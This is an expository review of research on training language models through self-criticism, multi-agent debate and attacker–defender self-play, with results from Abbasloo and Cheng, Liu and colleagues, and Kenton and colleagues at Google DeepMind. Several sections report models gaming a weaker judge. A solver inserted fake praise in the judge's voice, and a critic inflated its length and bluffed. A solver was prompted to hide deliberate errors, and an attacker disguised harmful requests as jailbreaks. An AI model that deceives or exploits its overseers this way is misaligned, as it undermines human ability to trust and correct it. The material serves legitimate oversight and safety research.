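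They trained two base models, Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-2 9B, and compared the results with those from three more-conventional kinds of training on the same data. One rewarded a single answer, another rewarded a second look, and the third rewarded the model for judging its own answer before revising it. Against eleven frontier challengers, the Self-Disagreement models gave up right answers less often than the models trained in these other ways, by an average of 25.3 percentage points for Qwen and 36.1 for Gemma.

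A model that never changed its mind would also score well on that measure, so the cases where it should yield matter too. The table gives the percentage of final answers that were correct in each situation, averaged over all 17 challengers.

| Situation | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first answer is right | 53.3 | 88.9 | 25.1 | 89.5 |
| Only the challenger is right | 84.1 | 53.3 | 93.2 | 55.4 |
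| Both are right | 98.7 | 99.6 | 94.8 | 98.6 |
| Neither is right | 3.5 | 4.3 | 10.1 | 3.8 |
| All situations | 63.5 | 75.8 | 52.1 | 67.4 |

Before training, Gemma gave up about three quarters of its right answers when wrongly challenged. It also accepted nearly every right correction, but mostly because it gave way to almost any challenge. Training for accuracy alone did not fix this. Over 290 steps, Qwen's first answers improved from 67.6% to 71.4% correct, but the share of right answers it gave up rose from 31.8% to 38.9%.

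### Better judgment or more stubbornness

Self-Disagreement made the models much better at keeping right answers when challenged, but worse at accepting right corrections. Overall accuracy still rose because the first answer alone was right more often than the challenger alone. For the trained Qwen model, these cases made up 41.2% and 13.0% of exchanges.

Weighted by their shares of the exchanges, better holding added 14.7 points for Qwen and worse yielding subtracted 4.0. Abbasloo and Cheng attribute 11.1 points of the total gain to "skill", but stubbornness could have produced part of that. If the trained Qwen model had kept every first answer, it would have scored about 73%, not far below its actual 75.8%.

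They ran further tests to separate judgment from stubbornness. In one, every version of a model received the same first answers and criticisms, so only its decision could differ. The average of the holding rate and the yielding rate is the useful measure here, because a model that ignores its challengers scores only 50%. Training raised this average from 68.7% to 73.8% for Qwen and from 59.0% to 76.2% for Gemma.

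Telling the base models to stand firm had little effect. Even when told to require proof beyond doubt before changing an answer, Qwen kept only 59.5% of its right answers and Gemma 30.9%. Abbasloo and Cheng also pushed the base models' output towards the first answer until they switched as rarely as the trained models. On benchmark questions with two outside critics, the average of the base models' holding and yielding scores was still 7 to 18 points below that of the trained models. Training therefore made the models less likely to change their answers and also improved their judgment of when to do so, more for Gemma than for Qwen.

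### How much the argument adds to the answer

A model might keep its right answers when they are challenged without gaining anything useful from the argument. Abbasloo and Cheng scored each model's answers on nine public benchmarks before and after self-criticism, so their results can be used to check for this.

| Model and training | First answer (%) | After its own criticism (%) |
|---|---|---|
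| Qwen, base model | 53.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen, accuracy only | 54.1 | 50.1 |
| Qwen, judging its own answer | 54.9 | 52.4 |
| Qwen, Self-Disagreement | 55.6 | 55.9 |
| Gemma, base model | 27.0 | 19.9 |
| Gemma, accuracy only | 37.0 | 23.1 |
| Gemma, judging its own answer | 37.1 | 29.3 |
| Gemma, Self-Disagreement | 36.9 | 37.8 |

Self-criticism made the answers worse for every other model in the table. After Self-Disagreement training, it had almost no effect, adding 0.3 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Gemma. Zhao and colleagues' critics, which worked within a single trace, also improved little on the solver's first answers.

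The trained models benefit from criticism that adds something new. On the probe, Abbasloo and Cheng compared the final answers with the better of two simple policies, always keeping the first answer or always taking the challenger's. The trained Qwen model beat the better policy by only 0.4 points after its own criticism, but by 8.4 points after criticism from GPT-5.5, a much stronger model. A model's own criticism can therefore be good enough to train on, yet do little to improve its answers once training is over.

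The models also found a right answer in only about 4% of the cases where both sides were wrong, even though the return for doing so was double.

### Which parts of the method matter

Two variants test whether the criticism needs to be specific and whether it needs to come from the model itself. In one, the criticism was always the same passage, which mentioned loose logic and a possible oversight but no specific error. Training against it raised Qwen's average score after criticism on the nine benchmarks by 2.7 points, compared with 5.9 for the full method. But the passage contained no proposed answer, so "incorrect" was always the right verdict and the model had no cases from which to learn to yield. This may explain the smaller gain as much as the lack of specific criticism does.

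In the other variant, a larger model, Qwen3-14B, wrote the criticism. The gain was 5.1 points, and its margin of error includes the full method's gain of 5.9. This is good evidence that training doesn't need a stronger critic, at least at this scale.

Rewarding the final answer helped the model keep its right answers. When the model went through the exchange but was rewarded only for its first answer, it abandoned a right answer on 14.0% of all questions, compared with 10.3% for the base model and 1.0% for the full method. Requiring a verdict without rewarding it lowered the figure to 2.9%.

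Rewarding the verdict seems to have made the model less willing to change its answer, but no better at judging when it should. Given identical exchanges, the version trained without a reward for the verdict kept 83.2% of its correct answers and yielded to 65.9% of correct challenges. The full method, which rewards it, kept 89.4% and yielded to 58.3%. The average of the two rates was therefore almost the same for both versions.

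Abbasloo and Cheng did not test the separate context on its own. Their closest comparison is the model that judged its answer in the original conversation, but that model trained without an adversarial critic and then faced one in the test. To isolate the effect of context, they would have needed to put the same critic, with the same instructions and rewards, inside the solver's trace.

### Conflicting solutions in place of a critic

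In Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning (SDRL), Liu and colleagues rely on random sampling to produce disagreement. The model solves a question eight times, and the program selects two of the solutions for a debate, either at random or by taking one with the most common answer and one with the second most common. If four solutions end in 12, three in 15 and one in 9, the second method pairs a solution ending in 12 with one ending in 15.

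The prompt labels one solution as the model's previous answer and the other as another agent's. The model must then list the conflicts, find specific errors, and either defend its answer or switch. The program shuffles the two solutions because the more common answer is more often right, and the model could otherwise learn to favour whichever came first. Both turns are scored against an answer key.

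Self-Disagreement's critic has to object even to a good answer. In SDRL, by contrast, both sides are sincere attempts to answer the question, so a conflict usually reflects real uncertainty in the model. But if all eight attempts share a mistake, none of them contradicts it. With random pairing, the two solutions may even have the same answer.

Liu and colleagues tested the models in debates among five copies. Each copy answered, read the others' answers and answered again before a majority vote. They compared SDRL with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on four mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy when the program paired the most common answers.

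| Model and training | One copy alone (%) | Vote before debate (%) | Vote after debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, DAPO | 30.8 | 32.8 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SDRL | 32.3 | 34.1 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, DAPO | 51.1 | 52.8 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, SDRL | 52.4 | 54.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 52.7 | 54.2 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, SDRL | 56.3 | 56.7 | 61.6 |

Debate barely changed the scores of the models trained with DAPO, but it raised the largest SDRL model's score by 4.9 points. These scores are averages that weight each benchmark equally, including two AIME contests of 30 problems each, so a few problems can change them noticeably. SDRL also used more training computation than DAPO. When Liu and colleagues cut the 4B model's SDRL training from 200 steps to 125, it still scored 55.8% after debate, compared with DAPO's 52.9%, but its vote before debate scored a point lower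 than DAPO's. The evidence that SDRL improves answers after debate therefore looks stronger than the evidence that it improves answers without debate.

The copies also revised their answers more productively. With the 4B model, 9.4% of answers went from wrong to right in a debate under SDRL, compared with 5.3% under DAPO, and 2.2% went from right to wrong, compared with 3.3% under DAPO.

The written criticism improved less clearly. A language model graded the correctness of the criticism from 0 to 3, and the average on AIME 2024 rose only from 0.46 to 0.47. Accuracy after debate rose from 28.3% to 36.0%, so much of that gain must have come from something other than more accurate criticism, such as the model getting better at judging which solution to trust.

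Liu and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of when debate should help. They represent an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer, and let p be the share on the right answer. In each round, the agent adds counts for the answers it reads and for its own critique of them. If its peers are no better informed on average, their answers leave p unchanged on average, and only the critique moves it:

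expected new p = old p + δ / (S + C)

S is the total count so far, C is the number added each round, and δ measures how much more the critique favours the right answer than the agent's existing belief does. S keeps growing, so each round helps less than the one before.

The agents' answers also become more alike as they read each other's work, which weakens the vote. In Liu and colleagues' formula, N agents whose answers have correlation ρ are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent agents, so five agents with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

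One of their examples shows how an error can spread. Five copies of the 4B model had to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k), which is 2k + 2. One copy then asked itself for the coefficient of k and gave 2 as its answer. After debate, more copies gave wrong answers, with longer reasoning. On MATH-500, wrong answers were consistently longer than right ones, and Liu and colleagues suspect that long wrong solutions dominated the shared context.

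### Consensus in place of an answer key

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025) keeps the separate contexts but drops the answer key. In its method, Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA), three copies of a model answer a question, read each other's reasoning and answer again. The majority answer replaces the key. Training raises the probability of reasoning traces that reached the majority answer and lowers that of the others.

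MACA's copies start with the same weights, and nobody tells them to disagree. Each copy is prompted to use the others' solutions as "additional advice". As in SDRL, disagreement comes from random sampling, but MACA rewards the majority answer whether or not it is right.

This works only if the majority is usually right. Across 742 problems, Samanta and colleagues found that 68.0% of majority responses were right, compared with 28.1% of minority responses. Of the several ways they tried to train on this signal, direct preference optimisation (DPO) was one of the most effective. It makes a preferred trace more probable relative to a rejected one.

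With DPO, the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH problems rose from 22.9% to 46.0% when it worked alone, and from 32.8% to 59.7% when three copies debated. These gains are probably smaller than they look, because Samanta and colleagues limited responses to 256 tokens. Zhao and colleagues measured 52.2% for a Llama model of the same size on MATH-500 before any extra training. Many of the untrained model's answers were probably cut off, and training taught it to be brief. Samanta and colleagues report that the improvements persisted without the limit, so brevity doesn't fully explain them.

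Their most surprising result is that the answer key seemed to matter so little. The debating Llama copies reached 60.8% on MATH after DPO training on consensus labels and 61.8% after training on true ones. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the figures were 83.0% and 81.6%. Labels from a debate also gave a larger gain than labels from a simple vote in six of eight comparisons. But the debate version also trained the model with its peers' answers in view, so label quality may not explain the whole difference.

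The method has a weakness when the majority is wrong. In one debate, the question was how far a car could go on a 12-gallon tank if it used 4 gallons to travel 100 miles. One copy gave the right answer, 300 miles, but the other two answered 48 and won the vote. Training on this debate would make the correct reasoning less probable.

MACA also reduces the disagreement it learns from. On GSM8K, the share of debates in which all three copies of a two-billion-parameter Qwen model agreed rose from 13.4% to 43.4%. Accuracy also rose, which means much of this agreement was on right answers. But a unanimous debate has no rejected trace to learn from, and without an answer key, the training doesn't correct errors that all the copies share.

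### What the separate critic costs

Self-Disagreement and SDRL both depend on reference answers, which limits them to questions such as mathematics problems and multiple-choice tests. Abbasloo and Cheng say they have no evidence for tasks where a program cannot check the answer. MACA can work without reference answers, but it still needs answers that a program can compare and count, so it would not extend easily to essays or advice.

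Leaving the critic unrewarded also has a drawback, because it removes any direct incentive to get better at finding errors. The critic could keep missing the same kind of mistake throughout training without losing any reward. Kenton and colleagues train the critic for this reason, although it may learn to persuade the judge instead of to find errors.

Because the critic has a separate context, a model trained with Self-Disagreement also doesn't challenge itself during ordinary reasoning. It answers a question in one pass, and to get the full exchange, someone has to run it three times or supply an objection from elsewhere. Without an objection, its answers are about as accurate as those of a model trained for accuracy alone. Qwen scored 55.6% with Self-Disagreement and 54.1% with accuracy training on the nine benchmarks, while Gemma scored 36.9% and 37.0%.

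## The view that the two sides need opposed rewards and a judge

Self-Disagreement depends on an answer key and does not reward its critic. Supporters of debate training want to reward the critic when the solver loses and have a judge decide who lost. The method could then work on questions without an answer key, as long as the judge can follow the argument.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this kind of training at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They began with the problem that people can train a system by judging its answers only while they can tell good answers from bad ones. In their game, two agents each answer a question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which agent gave the most useful true information. Each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning, so the game is zero-sum, meaning the two rewards always add up to zero.

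The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, honesty is the best strategy, and training that finds good strategies should find honest ones. In game theory, a *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Irving and colleagues hoped that at every equilibrium of their game, both agents would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. They left the question of whether lies are harder to defend to experiments.

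In one example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of each place's advantages. If both sides choose their best reply at every turn, one short line of argument is enough to settle the question.

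Irving and colleagues suggested using the same weights for both agents so that neither would be stronger. They also considered letting each agent read the other's internal activations, which would make the pair "one agent competing against itself" and make deliberate lies easy to discover. Once trained, the model could answer questions without holding a debate.

### How a weak judge could settle a hard question

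Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, to show how much a debate could add to a judge's abilities. H runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The problems H can help settle depend on how much argument it receives.

| What the judge receives | The answer is yes if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
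| The question, q | H(q) | P |
| The question and one argument | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| An argument and a reply | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many turns | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE |

Here ∃x means that Alice can find some argument x, and ∀y means that the argument holds up whatever Bob replies. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

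For example, suppose Alice says how many primes there are up to a very large number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that one number is prime.

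Irving and colleagues describe these results as "analogies only", because the results assume perfect play and because no practical model will reach all of PSPACE. In the prime-counting game, an honest Alice also has to know the exact count before she starts. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original framework assumed the honest side could simulate exponentially many steps. They designed protocols in which the honest side can win with polynomial work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

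Their judge needs only a constant number of human judgements, however long the computation. For a long legal contract, a person might read a few disputed sentences instead of the whole document. But the model has to write out its reasoning in steps that people could check, given enough time. The theorems don't cover answers that the model can't justify in this way.

### From pixels to short stories

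Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small network that saw only a few pixels of each image. An honest player and a liar each named a digit, then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge identified 59.4% of digits correctly from six random pixels, while the honest player won 88.9% of debates that revealed six pixels. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

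The liar had to commit to a digit before either player revealed a pixel. Without that rule, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The players chose their moves by searching through possible games, without any training, and neither could lie about a pixel's value. The experiment therefore showed an advantage for honesty when every piece of evidence is genuine, whereas a critic that writes text can make up an error.

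In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had two copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model debate questions about short stories. Both copies read the story. One defended the correct answer, and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, could see only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. After the debaters were trained through self-play with a form of DPO, the judge was right 4 percentage points more often. When the researchers instead trained a "consultant" to persuade the judge without an opponent, accuracy showed no such trend.

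Refutation seems to have contributed little to this gain. Averaged over the stages of training, the judge was right in 77% of debates, compared with 75% when it read two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. Debates in which each side had one turn, with no chance to reply, did as well as debates with two turns each.

Having an opponent may also have helped by changing what the model learned to write. The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than the untrained ones, while the consultant became repetitive. Debaters that did well with the training judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o judge (correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants), so they had probably learned arguments that work more generally.

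### One policy on both sides

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, provide the strongest evidence for the view. Their policy is a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept frozen during training. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that and soon exceeded it, so for most of training a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

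The problems resemble those in AIME. Kenton and colleagues used half for training and half for validation, and used the known answers only to measure progress. The baseline was a solver with the same judge but no critic. A further run replaced the judge with an answer key to show how much the policy could learn from true rewards.

The solver and the critic both reason privately, so the judge sees only the solution and the critique. The judge casts eight votes on whether the final answer is right. The solver earns r, the fraction of votes in its favor, and the critic earns 1 − r.

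The program trains the two roles on separate samples. For each question, it picks a turn at random and generates any earlier turns once, as fixed context. It then samples several responses at the chosen turn and continues each one to a verdict. Only the responses at that turn count towards the update.

If the program picks the critic's turn, it writes one solution and several critiques of it. Suppose the solver gets 8, 6, 4 and 2 of the eight votes after four critiques. The critic's rewards are then 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and their mean is 0.375. All four critiques are of the same solution, so the differences come from the critiques and from noise in the judge's votes. Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary training algorithm, but an algorithm that compared rewards as GRPO does would make the last two critiques more probable and the first two less probable.

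About half of each batch trains the solver and the rest trains the critic, and both halves update the same weights. For stability, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's. Debate training took longer to reach its peak, partly because of the lower learning rate and partly because only half of the batch trained the model to solve problems.

### How much of the gap debate closed

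The table shows each method's best accuracy on the validation problems.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 0.7263 |
| Judge, with debate | 0.7474 |
| True answers | 0.7730 |

The baseline scored 0.7263, debate scored 0.7474, and training on true answers scored 0.7730. Debate therefore recovered 0.0211, or about 45%, of the 0.0467 that the model lost by learning from a fallible judge instead of an answer key.

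That percentage is less certain than the improvement, because Kenton and colleagues pooled three baseline runs and four debate runs but had only one run with true answers. If that run's true peak were 0.7585, the lower bound they report, the 2.1-point gain would close about two thirds of the gap. They put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but warn that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several answers to one question as independent.

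Someone without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks, so accuracy after the peak matters more in practice than the peak itself. The baseline's accuracy fell as training continued, while its reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy levelled off after about 40% of the training steps and stayed near its peak.

### What happened to the judge

The baseline declined because the solver learned to exploit the judge's errors, which is known as *judge hacking*. To track it, Kenton and colleagues measured how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

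MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The judge accepts TP right answers and FP wrong answers, and it rejects TN wrong answers and FN right answers. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance.

A judge can have high accuracy and still accept too many wrong solutions. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts all 75, along with 20 of the 25 wrong ones, is 80% accurate. A judge that accepts 60 of the right ones and only 5 of the wrong ones is also 80% accurate. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.40 for the first judge and 0.54 for the second.

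Without a critic, the judge's MCC declined steadily. The solver began to write comments praising its own solution in the voices of the judge and an imaginary critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60%, almost all did. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One of these solutions is to a problem about a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch, given that letter 8 is already done. The solver wrongly assumed that letter 9 would come next and answered 128. It added the comments "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy win", and the judge accepted the answer. Letter 9 could also come later or be finished already. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, which gives 704 orders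 in all.

With debate, the judge's MCC held steady for much longer, and the solver stopped impersonating the judge, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Some critiques identified real errors, as the method's supporters hope. In one problem about the minimum of an expression, the solver found a lower bound for a quantity and assumed that positive numbers could reach it. The critic pointed out that at that value, a cubic equation has only one real root, but three are needed. The judge checked this and rejected the solution. In another exchange, the critic invented an objection to a correct solution, and the judge dismissed the objection.

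The judge's weaknesses may be easier to learn than mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues trained models on only a fifth of the problems, the model that learned from true answers did much worse on new problems than on its training problems. The gap in reward was smaller for the model that learned from the judge. The researchers suggest that a trick that fools the judge on one question will often work on others, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

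Irving and colleagues worried that self-play might cycle, with the agents learning honesty, forgetting how to catch lies, and then learning to lie again. Kenton and colleagues checked for this by matching solvers and critics from different stages of training. The solver improved for about the first 40% of the steps and the critic for about the first 25%, with no clear cycle afterwards.

Kenton and colleagues also tried a few other ways to protect the judge. Showing it two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking, and so did asking the solver for short numbered steps. In preliminary tests, debates with a frozen critic, a fixed outside model, did no better than the baseline, which suggests that the critic has to keep learning. However, they did not test their judge with a critic like Abbasloo and Cheng's, which also goes unrewarded but always uses the solver's latest weights.

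### Weaker judges and a rebuttal

To help people oversee models much more capable than they are, debate has to work when the judge couldn't solve the problem alone. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. In some runs, they also gave the solver a turn to answer the critique, with the same reward as for the original solution.

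Longer debate helped the weaker judge. Its MCC held up best with a critique and a rebuttal, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither. The solver's accuracy followed the same order, and with the rebuttal it came close to the level reached with the stronger judge and a single critique. Adding the rebuttal made no difference with the stronger judge, whose performance was already steady.

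The arguments themselves were less encouraging, since both sides turned to bold type and capital letters and the critic often bluffed. The extra turn clearly helped the judge but did not make the exchange more honest.

### Telling the solver to be wrong

In another test, Kenton and colleagues prompted the solver to deceive the judge by working out the right answer in private, then hiding a subtle mistake in the visible solution so that the final answer was wrong. Early in training, the solver followed the prompt. In one case, it revealed the deception by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

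The reward then overrode the instruction. Accuracy started much lower than usual but climbed to a similar peak, and by late in training the solver was solving the problems correctly. Kenton and colleagues think it is easier to convince the judge with a right answer than with a disguised wrong one. The critic didn't cause this change, because the solver also stopped following the instruction when it had no critic. But the critic did keep the judge reliable afterwards, as in the ordinary runs.

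Kenton and colleagues also told both roles to mislead the weaker judge. The solver's peak accuracy was about the same as in an ordinary debate, but the critic kept inventing errors and the judge believed them. They call this a relatively mild test because the bad intentions came from a prompt. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to correct.

### Why critiques have a word limit

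In early experiments without a length limit, the critic's text grew longer until it won on almost every question. The judge tended to favour longer arguments, and the critic had learned to exploit this. This also undermines the solver's training, because if every solution loses, right or wrong, the rewards are all close to zero and the solver has little to learn from.

Kenton and colleagues therefore capped critiques and rebuttals, but not the solver's original solution, at 50, 100 or 150 words. The prompt states the limit, and the penalty for exceeding it is proportional to the excess. Training went similarly under all three limits and reached similar peak accuracy, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game. They tested nothing between 150 words and no limit. They believe that debate training leads to judge hacking by default, unless something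 restrains the players.

The cap may not leave the critic enough room to explain a subtle error. In the prime-counting game, short statements are enough because the players have many turns to narrow the dispute down to one step. Kenton and colleagues' critic has only one turn. It also has to persuade the judge that the final answer is wrong, and a flaw in the reasoning doesn't prove that. The judge may have to work out the right answer itself, which is harder than checking one disputed step.

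Another experiment suggests that the judge limits how much the critic can achieve. Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained the critic using the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. So the critic can learn to recognise a wrong solution but has trouble convincing the judge. They suspect that the judge's votes are too noisy to learn from, or that the judge rarely changes its verdict.

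### An attacker and a defender in one model

In mathematics, researchers can check the judge against an answer key. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind SDRL) applies opposed rewards to safety training, where right and wrong are less clear-cut. In its method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both an attacker, which writes a prompt, and a defender, which responds to it. The attacker chooses the challenge instead of criticising a finished answer. As in the debate experiments, each side's reasoning is hidden from the other.

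The attacker rewrites requests, trying to disguise harmful ones and make benign ones look suspicious. A separate model, WildGuard, then labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the defender refused. The defender gains or loses an amount h for harmlessness and an amount f for refusing or answering appropriately.

| Prompt | Defender's response | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
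|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | h + f | −h − f |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −h − f | h + f |
| Benign | Harmless answer | h + f | −h − f |
| Benign | Refusal | h − f | f − h |

The benign prompts keep the defender from learning to refuse everything. Both roles also earn a reward for using the right format, and the attacker earns one for keeping harmful requests harmful and benign ones benign. Liu, Jiang and colleagues calculate advantages separately for each role, comparing attacks with attacks and defences with defences. They found this critical for training one model on two opposite rewards.

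### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that if the attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium in a simplified game, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt. In this game, an unsafe response scores −1, a safe one scores at least 0, and a plain refusal counts as safe. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the players are at an equilibrium, but some prompt would still get an unsafe response.

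1. The attacker could send that prompt every time and bring the score down to −1. At an equilibrium, it can't improve by switching, so the score must already be −1.
2. The defender could refuse every prompt and score at least 0.
3. The defender would therefore gain by changing only its own strategy, so the players were not at an equilibrium after all.

The theorem does not establish that training will reach an equilibrium. "Safe" means safe according to the reward model, so a harmful response counts as safe if the reward model wrongly scores it that way. The defender could also satisfy the theorem by refusing every request, so the theorem does not guarantee that the defender is useful.

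The rewards used in training also include the terms for format and faithfulness, which are not zero-sum. Liu, Jiang and colleagues treat these terms as constraints on what the players may do, and say the theorem still applies. But under one of these constraints the defender must not refuse benign requests, which rules out the refuse-everything strategy that the proof relies on. The argument still works if some permitted defender is safe on every prompt, but that is an additional assumption.

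In the proof, each player can also change its strategy while the other's stays fixed. With shared weights, an update to the defender can change the attacker too.

### What self-play added to safety training

Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The most useful comparison is with a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Training for both versions also included ordinary conversations, because the safety game alone made the model worse at following instructions.

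| Test | Before (%) | Fixed attacks (%) | Self-play (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, WildGuardTest | 16.9 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| Harmful responses, HarmBench | 13.1 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Harmful responses, DAN | 21.7 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Benign prompts answered, XSTest | 95.6 | 96.9 | 96.3 |
| Benign prompts answered, WildJailbreak | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.9 |
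| Win rate for instruction-following, AlpacaEval 2 | 36.9 | 35.5 | 38.1 |

The first four rows use adversarial prompts. Self-play clearly beat the fixed attacks on three of these tests and tied on the fourth, though it led to slightly more refusals of benign prompts that look harmful. But the defender still gave harmful responses to more than a third of the WildJailbreak attacks, far from the complete safety that the theorem describes at equilibrium.

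Results for the other models were broadly similar, with some drawbacks. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful responses on WildJailbreak fell from 67.5% to 21.4%, but its instruction-following win rate also fell, from 24.7% to 21.4%.

Since WildGuard supplied the rewards, the defender might have learned to write responses that WildGuard scores well instead of becoming safer. Liu, Jiang and colleagues therefore tested the models against automated attackers, with other models as judges. The success rate of one attacker, PAIR, against the 14B model fell from 21.8% before training to 10.8% after. The success rate of another, X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation, fell only from 76% to 66%. The gains therefore hold under other judges, but they are proportionally much smaller against X-Teaming.

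Training the two roles together also kept the attacks varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, presumably because the defender soon learned to resist any tactic the attacker overused.

Self-play gave the defender new attacks throughout training, but it also used about 50% more training samples than training on fixed attacks did, so some of its advantage may come from the extra samples. These comparisons also don't include an attacker with its own weights. They support training against an opponent that keeps producing new attacks, but they don't show that the opponent should be the same network as the defender.

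## The view that a network cannot supply its own opposition

The three views so far assume that one network can act as a useful opponent to itself. Sceptics argue that a critic with the solver's weights also has the solver's misconceptions, so it misses the errors that matter most. They also argue that much apparent self-criticism has no effect on the answer. If they are right, the extra computation would be better used for something else, such as sampling several answers and taking a vote.

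### What a shared misconception costs

To illustrate the first objection, suppose a solver gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a critic whose errors are independent of the solver's catches 70% of the wrong ones, or 14. If the critic instead shares a misconception with the solver that hides 15 of the 20 errors, it still catches 70% of the other five, but that is only 3 or 4.

Critics also raise false objections. Suppose the critic wrongly overturns 10% of the 80 right answers, and every error it catches turns into a right answer.

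| Critic | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Right answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Independent errors | 14 | 8 | 86 |
| Shared misconception | 3.5 | 8 | 75.5 |

With the shared misconception, self-criticism lowers accuracy. In general, it helps only if

(1 − a) × c > a × f

where a is the solver's accuracy, c is the share of wrong answers that the critic fixes, and f is the share of right answers that it spoils. Better solvers make this condition harder to meet, because they leave fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. At the rates in the example, even the independent critic does harm once the solver is right more than 87.5% of the time.

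The damage depends on what follows an objection, though. In the example, every objection changes the answer. The solver could instead draw a new answer and submit that to the critic, so that a right answer rejected by mistake could be drawn again. The result then depends on the critic's *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are right. The critic with the shared misconception accepts 72 right answers and 16.5 wrong ones, for a precision of 81.4%, which is now slightly above the solver's own 80% rather than below it. The independent critic's precision is 92.3%.

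### How much models have in common

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured the difference between a critic's precision and the solver's accuracy for 37 models on nine benchmarks in logic, mathematics and general knowledge. Models gained the least from checking their own answers and the most from checks by a model of a different family. Stronger solvers were also more likely to accept a wrong answer when it came from themselves or a closely related model. The critic judged each answer in a separate prompt, so a fresh context did not remove the problem.

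Lu and colleagues suggest a less damaging explanation for the small gains. A model that already checks its work while solving a problem leaves less for a second check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The older models gained more from checking themselves, which fits the explanation, but a count of phrases doesn't show that the earlier checks fixed anything.

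Using a different network doesn't guarantee independence either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. Among 349 models on another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

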